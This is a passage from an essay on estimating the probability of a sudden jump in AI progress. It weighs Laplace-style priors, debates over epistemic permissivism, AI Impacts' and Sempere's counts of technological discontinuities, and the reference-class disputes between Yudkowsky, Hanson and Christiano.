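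His preferred range was 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036 if each trial is a year. When he instead counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial, his central estimate rose from 4% to 8%, because the field was growing faster than research in general. Counting each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system raised it to 15%. Giving every 1% increase the same chance of success amounts to giving each factor of ten equal weight, so choosing how to define a trial involves the same choice as in the takeoff example.

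In his central case, Davidson initially gave each of the three definitions a weight of 30% and gave 10% to AGI being impossible. He then adjusted these weights for the failures so far. This gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave probabilities from 1% to 18%. He set the initial weights by intuition and wrote that "different people using this framework would arrive at different results".

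The framework makes it easier to see where forecasters disagree. Someone who began with a first-trial probability of 1/50 would have put the chance of 64 years without AGI at 43%, and someone who began with 1/1000 would have put it at 94%. Those 64 years therefore shift the odds between them by a factor of only 2.2. Davidson concluded that anyone who put AGI by 2036 below about 5% must be relying mainly on an expectation, from before the research began, that AGI would take centuries or longer.

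His 8% is a probability that AGI will arrive, and it has no bearing on whether it will arrive suddenly. It is also now a historical figure. He stopped counting at the end of 2020 and deliberately left out evidence of how close AI had come to AGI, which has changed a great deal since. A sudden jump isn't a goal that researchers set out to reach, so his reference classes don't carry over to it, but the formula does. With no jump so far and one virtual success in the last three rows, these are the chances of a jump in the ten years from 2026:

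| Starting prior | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 12% | 40% |
| Jeffreys (fixed number of years) | 6% | 23% |
| First-trial probability 1/50 | 8% | 14% |
| First-trial probability 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| First-trial probability 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

When the first-trial probability is 1/300 or lower, the result depends almost entirely on that probability and hardly at all on the starting date. If Ann's 1% refers to these ten years, she can reach it from either date with a first-trial probability a little above 1/1000. Bill cannot reach 30% by counting from 1956, because with one virtual success the result never exceeds 12.5%. If he counts from 2012, he needs a first-trial probability of about one in ten. Ann can then ask him why he would have given a jump that probability in the first year, which is a more specific question than why he believes in jumps.

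### Whether the evidence allows more than one prior

There might be a single rational probability for a sudden jump even if no formula yields it. Philosophers use the term "uniqueness" for the view that, for any body of evidence and any claim, only one attitude is rational. Permissivists think the same evidence sometimes allows more than one.

Roger White defended uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) with an example about pills. A permissivist thinks the evidence on some question makes belief and disbelief equally rational. She can study the evidence or swallow one of two pills at random, one causing belief and the other disbelief. Studying the evidence is plainly the better way to reach the truth, but if both conclusions are equally rational, it is hard to see what she gains by studying it instead of taking a pill.

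Miriam Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, answers that people weigh evidence by standards they expect to lead them to the truth. For a Bayesian, these standards include her prior. A pill might leave the permissivist with a belief that conflicts with her standards, or replace them with standards she now trusts less, so she has good reason to refuse it. White's side can still ask why she trusts her own standards over others that are just as rational. Schoenfield concedes that the permissivist has no independent reason, but points out that a defender of uniqueness also has to rely on his own standards when he claims they are uniquely rational. This is a good defence of Ann's right to keep her 1%, but it doesn't help a third person choose between Ann's number and Bill's.

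The permissivists' most intuitive case is ordinary scientific disagreement. Palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it would be odd to call most of them irrational. Alvin Goldman points out that two people rarely share all their evidence, since each has a lifetime of other experience. Schoenfield replies that the evidence about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers that any specialist can read. If the layout of grocery stores in Ohio also counted as relevant evidence, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more of the relevant evidence than a philosopher.

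She also asks what could make one exact probability correct. Everyone should be very confident that more than three hundred elephants exist, but general principles such as preferring the best explanation don't determine exactly how confident. Rudolf Carnap tried to find principles that would, and his project failed. A believer in uniqueness may have to accept a vast number of facts about rational probabilities that have no further explanation.

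Thomas Kelly argues against uniqueness in *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2014), part of a debate with White. He suggests that people can differ in how much they value believing truths compared with avoiding errors. Two people who agree that the evidence favours the Democrat in an election might then rationally settle on 70% and 60%. But someone who already thinks the Democrat has a 60% chance has no reason to say 70% just because she cares more about believing truths. Under any scoring system that rewards honest forecasts, she expects to do best by reporting 60%. Kelly's suggestion is more promising for someone who has no probabilities yet and has to decide how bold her prior should be.

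*Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist* (Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield, 2023) is a dialogue between the two sides. Horowitz and Dogramaci defend uniqueness by arguing that asking how likely something is presupposes one answer. A forecaster who announced both a 40% and a 60% chance of showers this afternoon would baffle her listeners. Schoenfield holds that no single set of standards ever supports both figures, but that two forecasters with different standards could each announce one of them.

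Subjective Bayesians go further than most permissivists. Bruno de Finetti, who did most to develop the view, held that probabilities are degrees of belief and that the main requirement on them is coherence. Suppose Bill gives a jump 30% and no jump 80%. He should then be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a jump comes and 80 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, so he would pay $1.10 for a certain return of $1. Ann's 1% and 99% avoid this guaranteed loss, and so do Bill's original 30% and 70%. Anyone defending a further rule has to show what mistake a coherent person makes by breaking it, which is hard to do for the rules in this section when they are applied to a sudden AI jump.

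Coherence alone seems to allow too much, since someone who gives a jump a probability of 99.9% because of a dream is coherent as long as she gives no jump 0.1%. De Finetti could answer that her other beliefs still constrain her, and he proved a theorem that shows how. If she thinks the order of results in an indefinitely long series doesn't affect their probability, her probabilities must be the same as if she believed in a fixed unknown chance and had a prior over its value. A flat prior gives Laplace's rule. Someone who regards technologies as interchangeable in this way will normally learn from how often they have jumped, but the theorem doesn't determine her prior.

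Schoenfield challenges defenders of uniqueness with the question of whether it will rain in Honolulu exactly 100 years from now. She argues that nobody regards any particular number as the only rational credence, and that even Dogramaci's own attitude is too vague to describe with a single number. In Horowitz and colleagues, Schoenfield imagines Horowitz replying that there is a precise answer that Horowitz doesn't know, just as she may not know how many gumballs are in a machine. Schoenfield finds uncertainty about a rational credence much harder to make sense of, if calling a credence rational expresses an expectation that it will be accurate. Anyone can also open the machine and count the gumballs, but nobody knows a similar way to check which credence is rational.

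## Counting sudden jumps in the history of technology

Ann and Bill had to choose their own inputs to the formal rules, so they might instead look for a starting probability in the record of earlier technologies. For this, Nanda recommended AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last revised substantially in April 2020. Its main authors, Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, wanted to know how often progress in other technologies had jumped, so that people could start from that figure and adjust it for whatever is special about AI.

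### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts looked for possible cases of sudden jumps by posting questions on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, this produced around ninety suggestions, of which about fifty had not yet been fully investigated at the end of 2019.

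For each suggestion they took up, the researchers looked for a measure with historical data. A cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, could be judged by the amount of cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth of cotton or the number of injuries to workers. Their choice of measure depended heavily on which data they could find. They left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

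They then worked out how fast the measure had been improving before each new data point. They treated progress as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and took the average rate between the previous data point and some earlier one. They kept the same trend after a single surprisingly fast gain, but usually started a new, faster trend after two in a row.

The size of a jump is then:

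years ahead = (progress since the last data point ÷ past yearly rate) − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

That puts the development just below the 100 years that AI Impacts requires for a "large" discontinuity. If the old rate had been 1.9 units a year instead of two, the same gain would have been 100 years ahead and qualified. If the measure had been growing exponentially by a third of a percent a year, which is also two units a year at a level of 600, the gain would have been 81 years ahead.

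In the last step, a researcher judged, without a formula, whether each discontinuity was a clear departure from a well-established trend. AI Impacts calls the ones that were "robust". When the earlier data are sparse or noisy, it isn't very surprising if the next point falls off the trend line.

### Ten events

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities, meaning sudden jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 equaled at least 100 years of progress. Only 14 of the 88 were both large and robust, and they occurred in 12 of the trends. Ten events caused these 14 discontinuities, since one event can affect several measures.

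| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | The ship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
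| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
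| 1987 | The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The causes varied a good deal. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points to several features of nuclear weapons that could explain the largest jump in the table. They released energy from the atomic nucleus, which stores far more per unit of weight than chemical bonds do. The chain reaction that releases this energy needs a minimum mass of material to work. By the time scientists understood that such weapons were possible, they were already worth pursuing on a huge scale, and the United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project.

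Before nuclear weapons, explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power over roughly a thousand years. An early atomic bomb had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years, going from 2 to 4,500 times would have taken about 11 more doublings, or some 5,600 years. AI Impacts' fuller data give about 7,000 years. If the earlier trend is treated as linear instead of exponential, the same rough figures put the bomb three million years ahead of it. However, it's unclear whether nuclear weapons made a given amount of explosive power any cheaper, so there may have been no jump in explosive power per dollar.

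The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic resulted from fairly steady progress. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that the record-holding liners averaged by 1909, but it couldn't fly anything like the 1,600 miles needed to cross the ocean. Aircraft speed and range improved over the next 16 years, but this had no effect on the transatlantic speed record until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing about four times as fast as the best liner.

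The intercontinental missile crossed a similar threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. The first one to cross therefore had to be far faster than any aircraft. Grace notes that someone following rocket speeds could have predicted this jump, although it would have surprised anyone following only the transatlantic speed record.

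The discovery of high-temperature superconductors was unexpected. Superconductors lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature, which physicists thought theory limited to about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and in 1987 a related compound did so above 90 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and at that rate the second discovery came 140 years early. The record also rose much faster after the jump, by 5.7 kelvin a year.

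Discontinuities and changes in the rate of progress often seem to occur together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, a person who sees a discontinuity should also expect faster progress afterwards.

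### How early the *Great Eastern* was

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's iron steamship *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) measured how far ahead of its time the ship was by comparing it with the trend for the Royal Navy's largest battleships. This was a reasonable substitute, because three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of any kind had been only slightly bigger than the largest of those battleships.

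If naval ships were growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead by tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead by weight. But the navy's ships had been growing at an increasing rate, and their tonnage also fits a hyperbola:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

The constants c and d come from the data. The denominator shrinks steadily and reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula gives an infinite tonnage. The curve passes every possible ship size by then, so no ship from 1858 could be more than 11 years ahead of it in tonnage. The *Great Eastern* was the full 11 years ahead by tonnage and about 13 years ahead by weight. The navy's ships had eleven discontinuities in tonnage of at least ten years on the usual trends and none on the hyperbola.

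It isn't obvious which curve Ann and Bill should prefer. The hyperbola fits the naval record well up to that point, but it reaches infinite ship size in 1869, and by many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship than the *Great Eastern*. AI Impacts preferred the exponential because exponential growth is much more common in technological progress. Even with an exponential, the size of the lead depends on the years used to estimate the growth rate. A lead of 416 years implies that naval tonnage had been growing by about 0.4% a year. The record rose from 2,530 tons in 1804 to 3,759 in 1852, or about 0.8% a year, and at that rate the *Great Eastern* would have been a little over 200 years ahead.

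In *Discontinuous Progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere instead looked at when another ship first exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s length. That happened in 1899, which makes the *Great Eastern* 41 years early. His method avoids extrapolation, but it can only be used in hindsight.

Sempere also found that the size of the jump in the fastest journey around the world depends on the scale used. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend if progress is measured in hours saved, but 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the time counts as the same amount of progress. Only the second figure would pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

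Another difficulty is that some apparent jumps in technology are partly sudden changes in what people were willing to pay for. The *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure. Its owners never filled its cargo holds, and it ran at a loss for years before a new company bought it and used it to lay telegraph cable. As far as Grace could tell, it existed because Brunel thought it was a good idea. The Paris Gun may be a similar case. It fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record AI Impacts knew of was about one mile, but the shells were small and the gun could hit only targets the size of a city. Perhaps engineers could have built one much earlier, but nobody had wanted to.

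### Several base rates from one dataset

A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of past cases. AI Impacts calculated several base rates for large robust discontinuities from the same trends. They range from 0.02% to about 33% because they measure different things.

| Base rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 32% of trends | How likely is a trend to contain at least one such jump somewhere in the period studied? |
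| 0.1% a year, averaged over trends | How likely is a jump in one year of a typical trend? |
| 0.02% a year, all years pooled | How likely is a jump in a year picked at random from the whole dataset? |
| 1.4% of new data points | How likely is the next data point to be a jump? |
| 14% of total progress | How likely is it that a measure passed a particular level during a jump? |

The 32% comes from 12 trends out of 38 and isn't tied to any period of time. A trend that covers thousands of years has had far more chances to jump than one that covers fifty, but each counts once. If a trend had a steady 0.1% chance of jumping each year, it would take about 385 years for the chance of at least one jump to reach 32%. Anyone who wants to use the 32% to estimate the probability of a jump in the next ten years must first decide how to spread it over time.

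The two yearly figures differ because one averages the trends' separate rates, while the other pools all their years and so gives long trends more weight. Suppose one trend has a single jump in 4,000 years and another has a single jump in 50 years. Their separate rates are 0.025% and 2%, which average about 1%. Pooling the years gives two jumps in 4,050 years, or 0.05%. AI Impacts warns that thousands of early years with poor data heavily influence its pooled figure. The data could easily miss jumps in those years, so the average over trends is probably the better guide to modern conditions.

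The figure for new data points depends on how often people record them. Suppose a field reports five new records a year on some measure. If each had a 1.4% chance of being a large robust discontinuity, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 51%, which is hardly believable for jumps worth a century of progress. AI Impacts' data points were often years or decades apart, which left more time for surprises to accumulate. Bill would need a reason to think that records a few months apart are as likely to be jumps as those. Davidson faced the same problem when deciding what to count as one trial.

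The 14% figure may be the most relevant to someone worried about a particular threshold, such as AI that can do most research without human help. Jumps are rare, but they can account for a much larger share of progress than of time. Suppose a measure gains one unit a year for 900 years and another 100 units in a single jump. The jump happens in only about 0.1% of the years but supplies 10% of the progress. If we know only that the measure passed some level, there is a 10% chance that it did so in the jump.

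The frequency of large jumps also depends heavily on the kind of measure. AI Impacts classed 16 of its trends as product features, meaning desirable qualities other than the product's main purpose, such as a ship's size. These trends averaged two large discontinuities each, counting those that were not robust, while the other 22 averaged 0.3. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had none. Six trends are too few to establish that performance never jumps, and Laplace's rule would still give the next such trend a 12.5% chance of having a large discontinuity.

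Ann and Bill could therefore both cite AI Impacts accurately. Ann's 1% is what a yearly rate of 0.1% gives over ten years, and Bill's 30% is close to the share of trends that ever jumped. They would agree about the historical cases but disagree about which question to use them to answer.

### Why these figures are at best an upper bound

AI Impacts chose its trends by looking for jumps, so they are not a fair sample of technology. Suppose 40 of 1,000 technologies have had a jump, and people asked for examples name 30 of those 40 and 60 of the other 960. A researcher who investigates all 90 suggestions finds that a third of them jumped, although the true rate is 4%. AI Impacts acknowledges this problem and says the share of its trends that jumped could at best set an upper limit on how common such jumps are. Calculating how far below that limit the true rate lies would require knowing how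 much more readily people suggest technologies that jumped.

Some features of the method could make the count of jumps too low. The researchers studied several trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside those years. They also required a clear earlier trend, which excludes jumps in periods with poor records. A threshold of 100 years is harder to reach in a fast-moving field, as the Epoch Capabilities Index example showed. This may help explain why seven of the nine robust events since 1900, including those that represent less than 100 years of progress, happened by 1960. The upper bound therefore applies to the kind of jumps AI Impacts could detect, and a different definition of a jump could give a higher rate.

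The ten events also provide less evidence than ten separate technologies would. Four of them set records for crossing the Atlantic (two telegraph cables, an aircraft and a missile), and the *Great Eastern* laid one of the cables. Removing one or two topics from the study could change its results considerably.

Grace expected further checking to change many details but thought the list of robust events would not gain or lose more than three entries. She also concluded from the investigation that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. This gives some support to Nanda's claim that historical studies can change people's estimates, at least those of someone who has spent years working on such a study.

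### Sempere's sample of 50 technologies

Sempere had noticed the selection problem when he studied the *Great Eastern*. Someone had told him about the ship because it was surprising, so he thought it was weak evidence of how common such cases are. He suggested working through an existing list instead, and later did so with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology. Its editors presumably did not have sudden jumps in mind when they compiled it. The list included aviation, glass, condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines.

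He read briefly about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had ever been discontinuous. He thought 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. The big ones were in aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA.

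Sempere didn't define "big" by a threshold in years, so he still had to translate his count into AI Impacts' terms. He assumed that a third of his 12 cases would prove large and robust if thoroughly investigated, which leaves four in 50, or 8%. That third was close to AI Impacts' 32%. But he also thought that requiring robustness excluded real jumps with poor records, such as the fall in book prices after Gutenberg's press. AI Impacts had left that case out because the earlier price trend was too uncertain.

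His approach avoids the worst of the selection problem, but it relies much more on one person's opinion. He suspected that his interest in sudden jumps made him see too many of them, and suggested combining the judgements of several people. The sample is also small. Even if it were perfectly random and he had judged every case correctly, a count of 12 in 50 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 37%, and a count of 4 in 50 with one from about 3% to 19%. (These are standard 95% intervals.)

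### The exchange with AI Impacts

A researcher from AI Impacts replied that 8% seemed reasonable but might be too high. He described the group's investigation as a series of filters. People suggested candidates from among all technologies, and the researchers did a little reading to find the strong ones. They then collected data to see which had beaten the trend by more than ten years, and kept the large and robust cases. The 32% was the share of strong candidates that passed the remaining filters. Sempere's 24% was roughly the share of all technologies that would become strong candidates. Multiplying the two gives 7.7%, almost the same as Sempere's four in 50.

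The researcher then looked at the eight of Sempere's 50 technologies that AI Impacts had also investigated. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausible big discontinuities and the other as a possible medium-sized one. AI Impacts had found large robust discontinuities in three. Three out of seven is 43%, which suggests that 32% is too low a survival rate for Sempere's cases and that his final figure should be about 10%.

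But many of Sempere's entries were whole fields. Robotics includes many technologies, any of which might jump, while the history of condoms is narrow. If jumps are rare in individual technologies, most broad fields could still contain one, so the rate for fields would be higher than the rate for a specific technology. The researcher thought it plausible that AI should count as a broad field, which would make the rate for fields appropriate. But he wasn't sure this was the right way to think about safety, because a jump in diagnosing cancer would be much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

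Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to show much. If the true survival rate were 32%, the chance of exactly two successes in eight would be 28% and of exactly three, 27%, so finding three was no reason to change his estimate. He then divided his list into 21 broad technologies and 29 narrower ones. The share with big discontinuities was 24% in both groups, though medium-sized discontinuities were more common among the broad technologies, at 29% compared with 10%. These results count somewhat against the researcher's explanation, but Sempere drew the line between broad and narrow himself, and the equal shares are based on only five broad technologies and seven narrower ones with big discontinuities.

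When Sempere cited his sample in a later online debate about AI, a critic accepted 24% as a reasonable probability of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but disputed many of the individual cases. The critic saw aviation, nuclear weapons, spaceflight and PCR as the beginnings of new abilities, with little or no earlier progress on the same measure. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also treats beginnings separately, because a first step up from zero is infinitely many years ahead of a flat trend.

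The critic also doubted that petroleum, radar, radio, cars and transistors were relevant jumps. Radar improved very quickly during the Second World War, for instance, but governments were also spending far more on it. A rise in the use of petroleum might show only that a better product had replaced a worse one. Another participant pointed out that, in data from the economist William Nordhaus, the computing power a dollar could buy grew at almost the same rate before and after 1959, when engineers invented the type of transistor Sempere had in mind.

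That left printing, rockets and probably aluminium. Nuclear weapons also count under AI Impacts' approach, which compared the bomb with earlier explosives. So four of the 12 cases remain, the same third that Sempere had guessed. This match only weakly supports his 8%, because the critic admitted knowing very little about most of these technologies and AI Impacts had not judged any jump from the printing press to be robust.

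### From yearly rates to a ten-year chance

Sempere also calculated how long technologies took to produce their first big discontinuity. Counting from the first mention of each technology, the average was 1,055 years, which corresponds to a chance of about 0.1% a year. But some of these technologies have very long histories, and the earliest big discontinuities in his list were printing in 1450 and petroleum around 1850. He therefore repeated the calculation without printing, counting from 1750, around the beginning of the Industrial Revolution, or from when the technology began if that was later. The average fell to 88 years, or a chance of about 1% a year.

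If the yearly chance r stays the same, the chance of at least one jump in ten years is

1 − (1 − r)^10

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | AI Impacts, all years pooled | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | AI Impacts, averaged over trends | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | Sempere, counting from first mention | 1.0% |
| 1% | Sempere, counting from 1750 or later | 9.6% |

The starting date alone changes Sempere's ten-year chance from 1% to 9.6%, much as it changed the results of Laplace's rule. There is good reason to prefer the later date, because medieval conditions are a poor guide to how quickly a modern industry can change. But both of his averages measure the wait only for technologies that eventually had a big jump, so they leave out all the years of technologies that never had one.

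Those years can make a large difference. The 11 technologies in his later count took 969 years in total to reach a big discontinuity. If the 38 technologies without one had each existed for 150 years since 1750, they would add 5,700 years. Eleven jumps in about 6,700 years is a rate of 0.16% a year, or 1.6% over ten years. Sempere allowed for this by multiplying a chance of about 10% that a technology ever has a large robust discontinuity by a yearly chance of 1% for technologies that do, which gives 0.1% a year. He treated that as a starting point and raised it for AI.

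Sempere and AI Impacts both arrive at 0.1% a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Sempere used AI Impacts' survival rate to get from 24% to 8%, and AI Impacts' own figure comes from trends chosen because they were suspected of containing jumps. Still, if Ann and Bill both mean a large robust discontinuity in the next ten years, these counts fit Ann's number much better than Bill's. Bill's 30% requires a yearly rate of 3.5%, which is 35 times the average that AI Impacts found even in those trends.

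## Choosing which history to compare AI with

Bill can accept every count that AI Impacts and Sempere made and still keep his 30%. They counted jumps in ships, telegraphs and superconductors, and their rates apply to AI only if AI belongs with those technologies. Bill may think it belongs with a different set of past events, in which sudden change was normal.

### One event in many classes

A reference class is a set of past cases that someone treats as comparable to the present one. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty of choosing one using the example of John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. To estimate Smith's chance of living to sixty-one, we could look at fifty-year-old Englishmen or at people with tuberculosis, and we would get very different answers. Each of Smith's many other properties put him in another class. The philosopher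 Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class and recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses an example in which that advice fails. A thousand people attend a rodeo and only 10 of them pay. Of the 10 former boy scouts there, 9 paid, and of the 3 Canadians, 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we go by the whole crowd, 33% if we go by the Canadians and 10% if we go by the scouts. The scouts and the Canadians are both narrower classes than the crowd, but neither group contains the other, and there are no other Canadian scouts to count. All three percentages are correct, and we can't tell from them which one to use for Alfred.

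(Taken literally, the numbers do clear him. Nine scouts and two Canadians can fit among ten payers only if someone in both groups paid, and Alfred is the only candidate. With 11 payers the percentages would hardly change and the question would be open.)

Many philosophers thought the reference class problem affected only people who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also affects versions of the other main interpretations, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. He proposed treating all probabilities as conditional. Alfred then has a 10% chance of being a gatecrasher given that he was a scout and a 33% chance given that he is Canadian, and the two figures don't contradict each other. But Hájek conceded that someone who has to act still needs to know which figure to rely on.

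### Reference class tennis

Around 2009, contributors to LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, argued over how to classify the "singularity", here meaning a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves. Yudkowsky's post *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* sets out three classes.

| Who proposed it | Class | Past members | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
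| taw, a LessWrong contributor | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Prophecies such as the apocalypse of Daniel | Nothing will happen |
| Robin Hanson, an economist | Shifts to a faster mode of growth | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The whole economy will speed up |
| Yudkowsky | Huge changes in how optimization works | The origin of life, the start of human design | Forecasts of continuity will be far too cautious |

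(Optimization here means any process that finds workable designs, such as natural selection or engineering.) Yudkowsky called the exchange "reference class tennis". He pointed out that, whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that AI was similar to the class that fits the result and different from the others.

According to taw, the beliefs in his class succeeded 0% of the time. Under Laplace's rule, 100 failures in a row would still leave a probability of about 1% that the next one succeeds. The 0% also depends on how much has to change before the world counts as new. In a related discussion, Yudkowsky listed nuclear weapons, powered flight, computers and the internet as developments that a forecaster relying on precedent would have missed. His opponent replied that none of them had disturbed larger trends, such as economic growth of about 3% a year, but conceded that the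 Industrial Revolution might be a better counterexample.

Yudkowsky's own class has a different fault. It includes only huge changes, so a person must already believe that AI will bring one before putting AI in it. He offered the class mainly to show how easy it is to come up with one, and said he would rather reason about causes.

By Hanson's figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Each transition therefore made growth about 57 to 270 times faster. If the next transition is similar, output would double every 3 to 14 weeks. Yudkowsky quotes Hanson's own extrapolation as one to two weeks.

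These figures can also produce very different priors for when the next transition will come. They include three transitions in about 550 million years, so the chance of one in any given decade is about 1 in 18 million. But if we measure time in doublings, the three completed modes lasted about 16, 9 and 7.5 doublings, or about 11 per transition. At that rate, the chance of another transition in the next decade is about 6%. Ann and Bill could agree to use Hanson's class and still differ by a factor of a million, for much the same reason that Davidson's results depended on what he counted as a trial.

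### When the outside view works

Psychologists call forecasting from the record of similar cases the outside view, and forecasting from the details of the present case the inside view. Experiments often favour the outside view. In one, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is also when they said they usually finished.

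Yudkowsky accepts these results but thinks they hold only when the new case resembles past cases as closely as those resemble each other and has much the same causes, as with a student's next essay. He compares such a forecast to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. He thinks animal brains, farming and self-improving AI are too different from each other for this comparison to work, so in his view the experiments do not justify accepting Hanson's estimate without considering arguments about how AI would improve itself.

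Hanson replied that he had never tried to stop the discussion. He had answered Yudkowsky's arguments about AI at length, and he objected that they used poorly grounded concepts. He described the inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum. Outside views tend to use surface features that people already know to be useful, while inside views use concepts about internal workings and longer chains of inference. He thought both sides should examine how reliable their concepts were, including "intelligence" and "self-improving", and how well other people had done with them.

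This is a reasonable defence, because expecting a type of argument to be weak is different from refusing to hear it. But it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's more serious charge, which was that people decide what they believe and then search for a class that supports it. His example was contact between humans and aliens. Hanson thought the obvious comparison was with past contacts between human societies. Yudkowsky asked why he shouldn't instead use the same history to forecast very peaceful aliens, by extrapolating a trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced.

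The outside view has also worked for some longer-term forecasts. Taw's side pointed to repeated predictions that resources would run out and end economic growth, or that one political party had won a permanent majority. Anyone who ignored the details and looked at earlier decades would have forecast better. Yudkowsky called these good examples, though possibly cherry-picked.

His similarity condition is also less damaging to AI Impacts' study than it first appears. A pyramid is about as different from a superconductor as either is from AI, so AI may be no further from the past cases than they are from each other. However, the jumps in such a mixed class have no common cause. The class average may be a fair estimate for someone who knows only that AI is a technology, but Ann and Bill know much more.

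### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The dispute resumed in September 2021, when Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a report on when advanced AI might arrive, discussed AI forecasting in an online chat that they later published. Christiano said he expected AI to develop like early computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels or almost any other technology, and that Yudkowsky seemed to expect it to develop like nuclear weapons. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would instead say that the whole history of technology pointed towards a sudden takeoff.

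Yudkowsky answered that the Wright brothers' first aircraft was as good an example as the atomic bomb. He thought of AGI as an innovation, a particular thing that somebody gets to work, whereas Christiano thought of it as an industry whose performance people can plot over time. Christiano agreed that this was a real difference, but argued that innovations usually start small and turn into industries before they matter much. The Wright brothers' aircraft, for instance, had to become far better before it was important.

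Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano wanted to dismiss the atomic bomb as well. He said someone could surely draw a graph that made even nuclear weapons look unexceptional, perhaps by plotting destruction against the spending of the whole industry. Christiano replied that he thought a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars after the Manhattan Project would have made the bomb significantly better value than other weapons, but not absurdly so. AI Impacts had also found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

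Christiano thought the most extreme plausible case for AI would resemble nuclear weapons, with somebody spending $100 billion for a chance at a decisive advantage. He also thought it was no coincidence that the country that built the bomb already accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. If he is right, even this case gives little support to the idea that a small project could suddenly overtake everyone else.

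When pressed on the comparison, Yudkowsky said he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different". He said he would not be so much more worried about AI than about coal, nuclear weapons or virology if it were just like them. The nuclear comparison was Christiano's description of Yudkowsky's position, and it understated how unusual Yudkowsky expected AGI to be. It would also be a poor source of a prior, because almost all of the resulting probability would come from having chosen the bomb. A class whose only member is the atomic bomb has a jump rate of 100%, which Laplace's rule lowers to 67%.

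### Crowded fields

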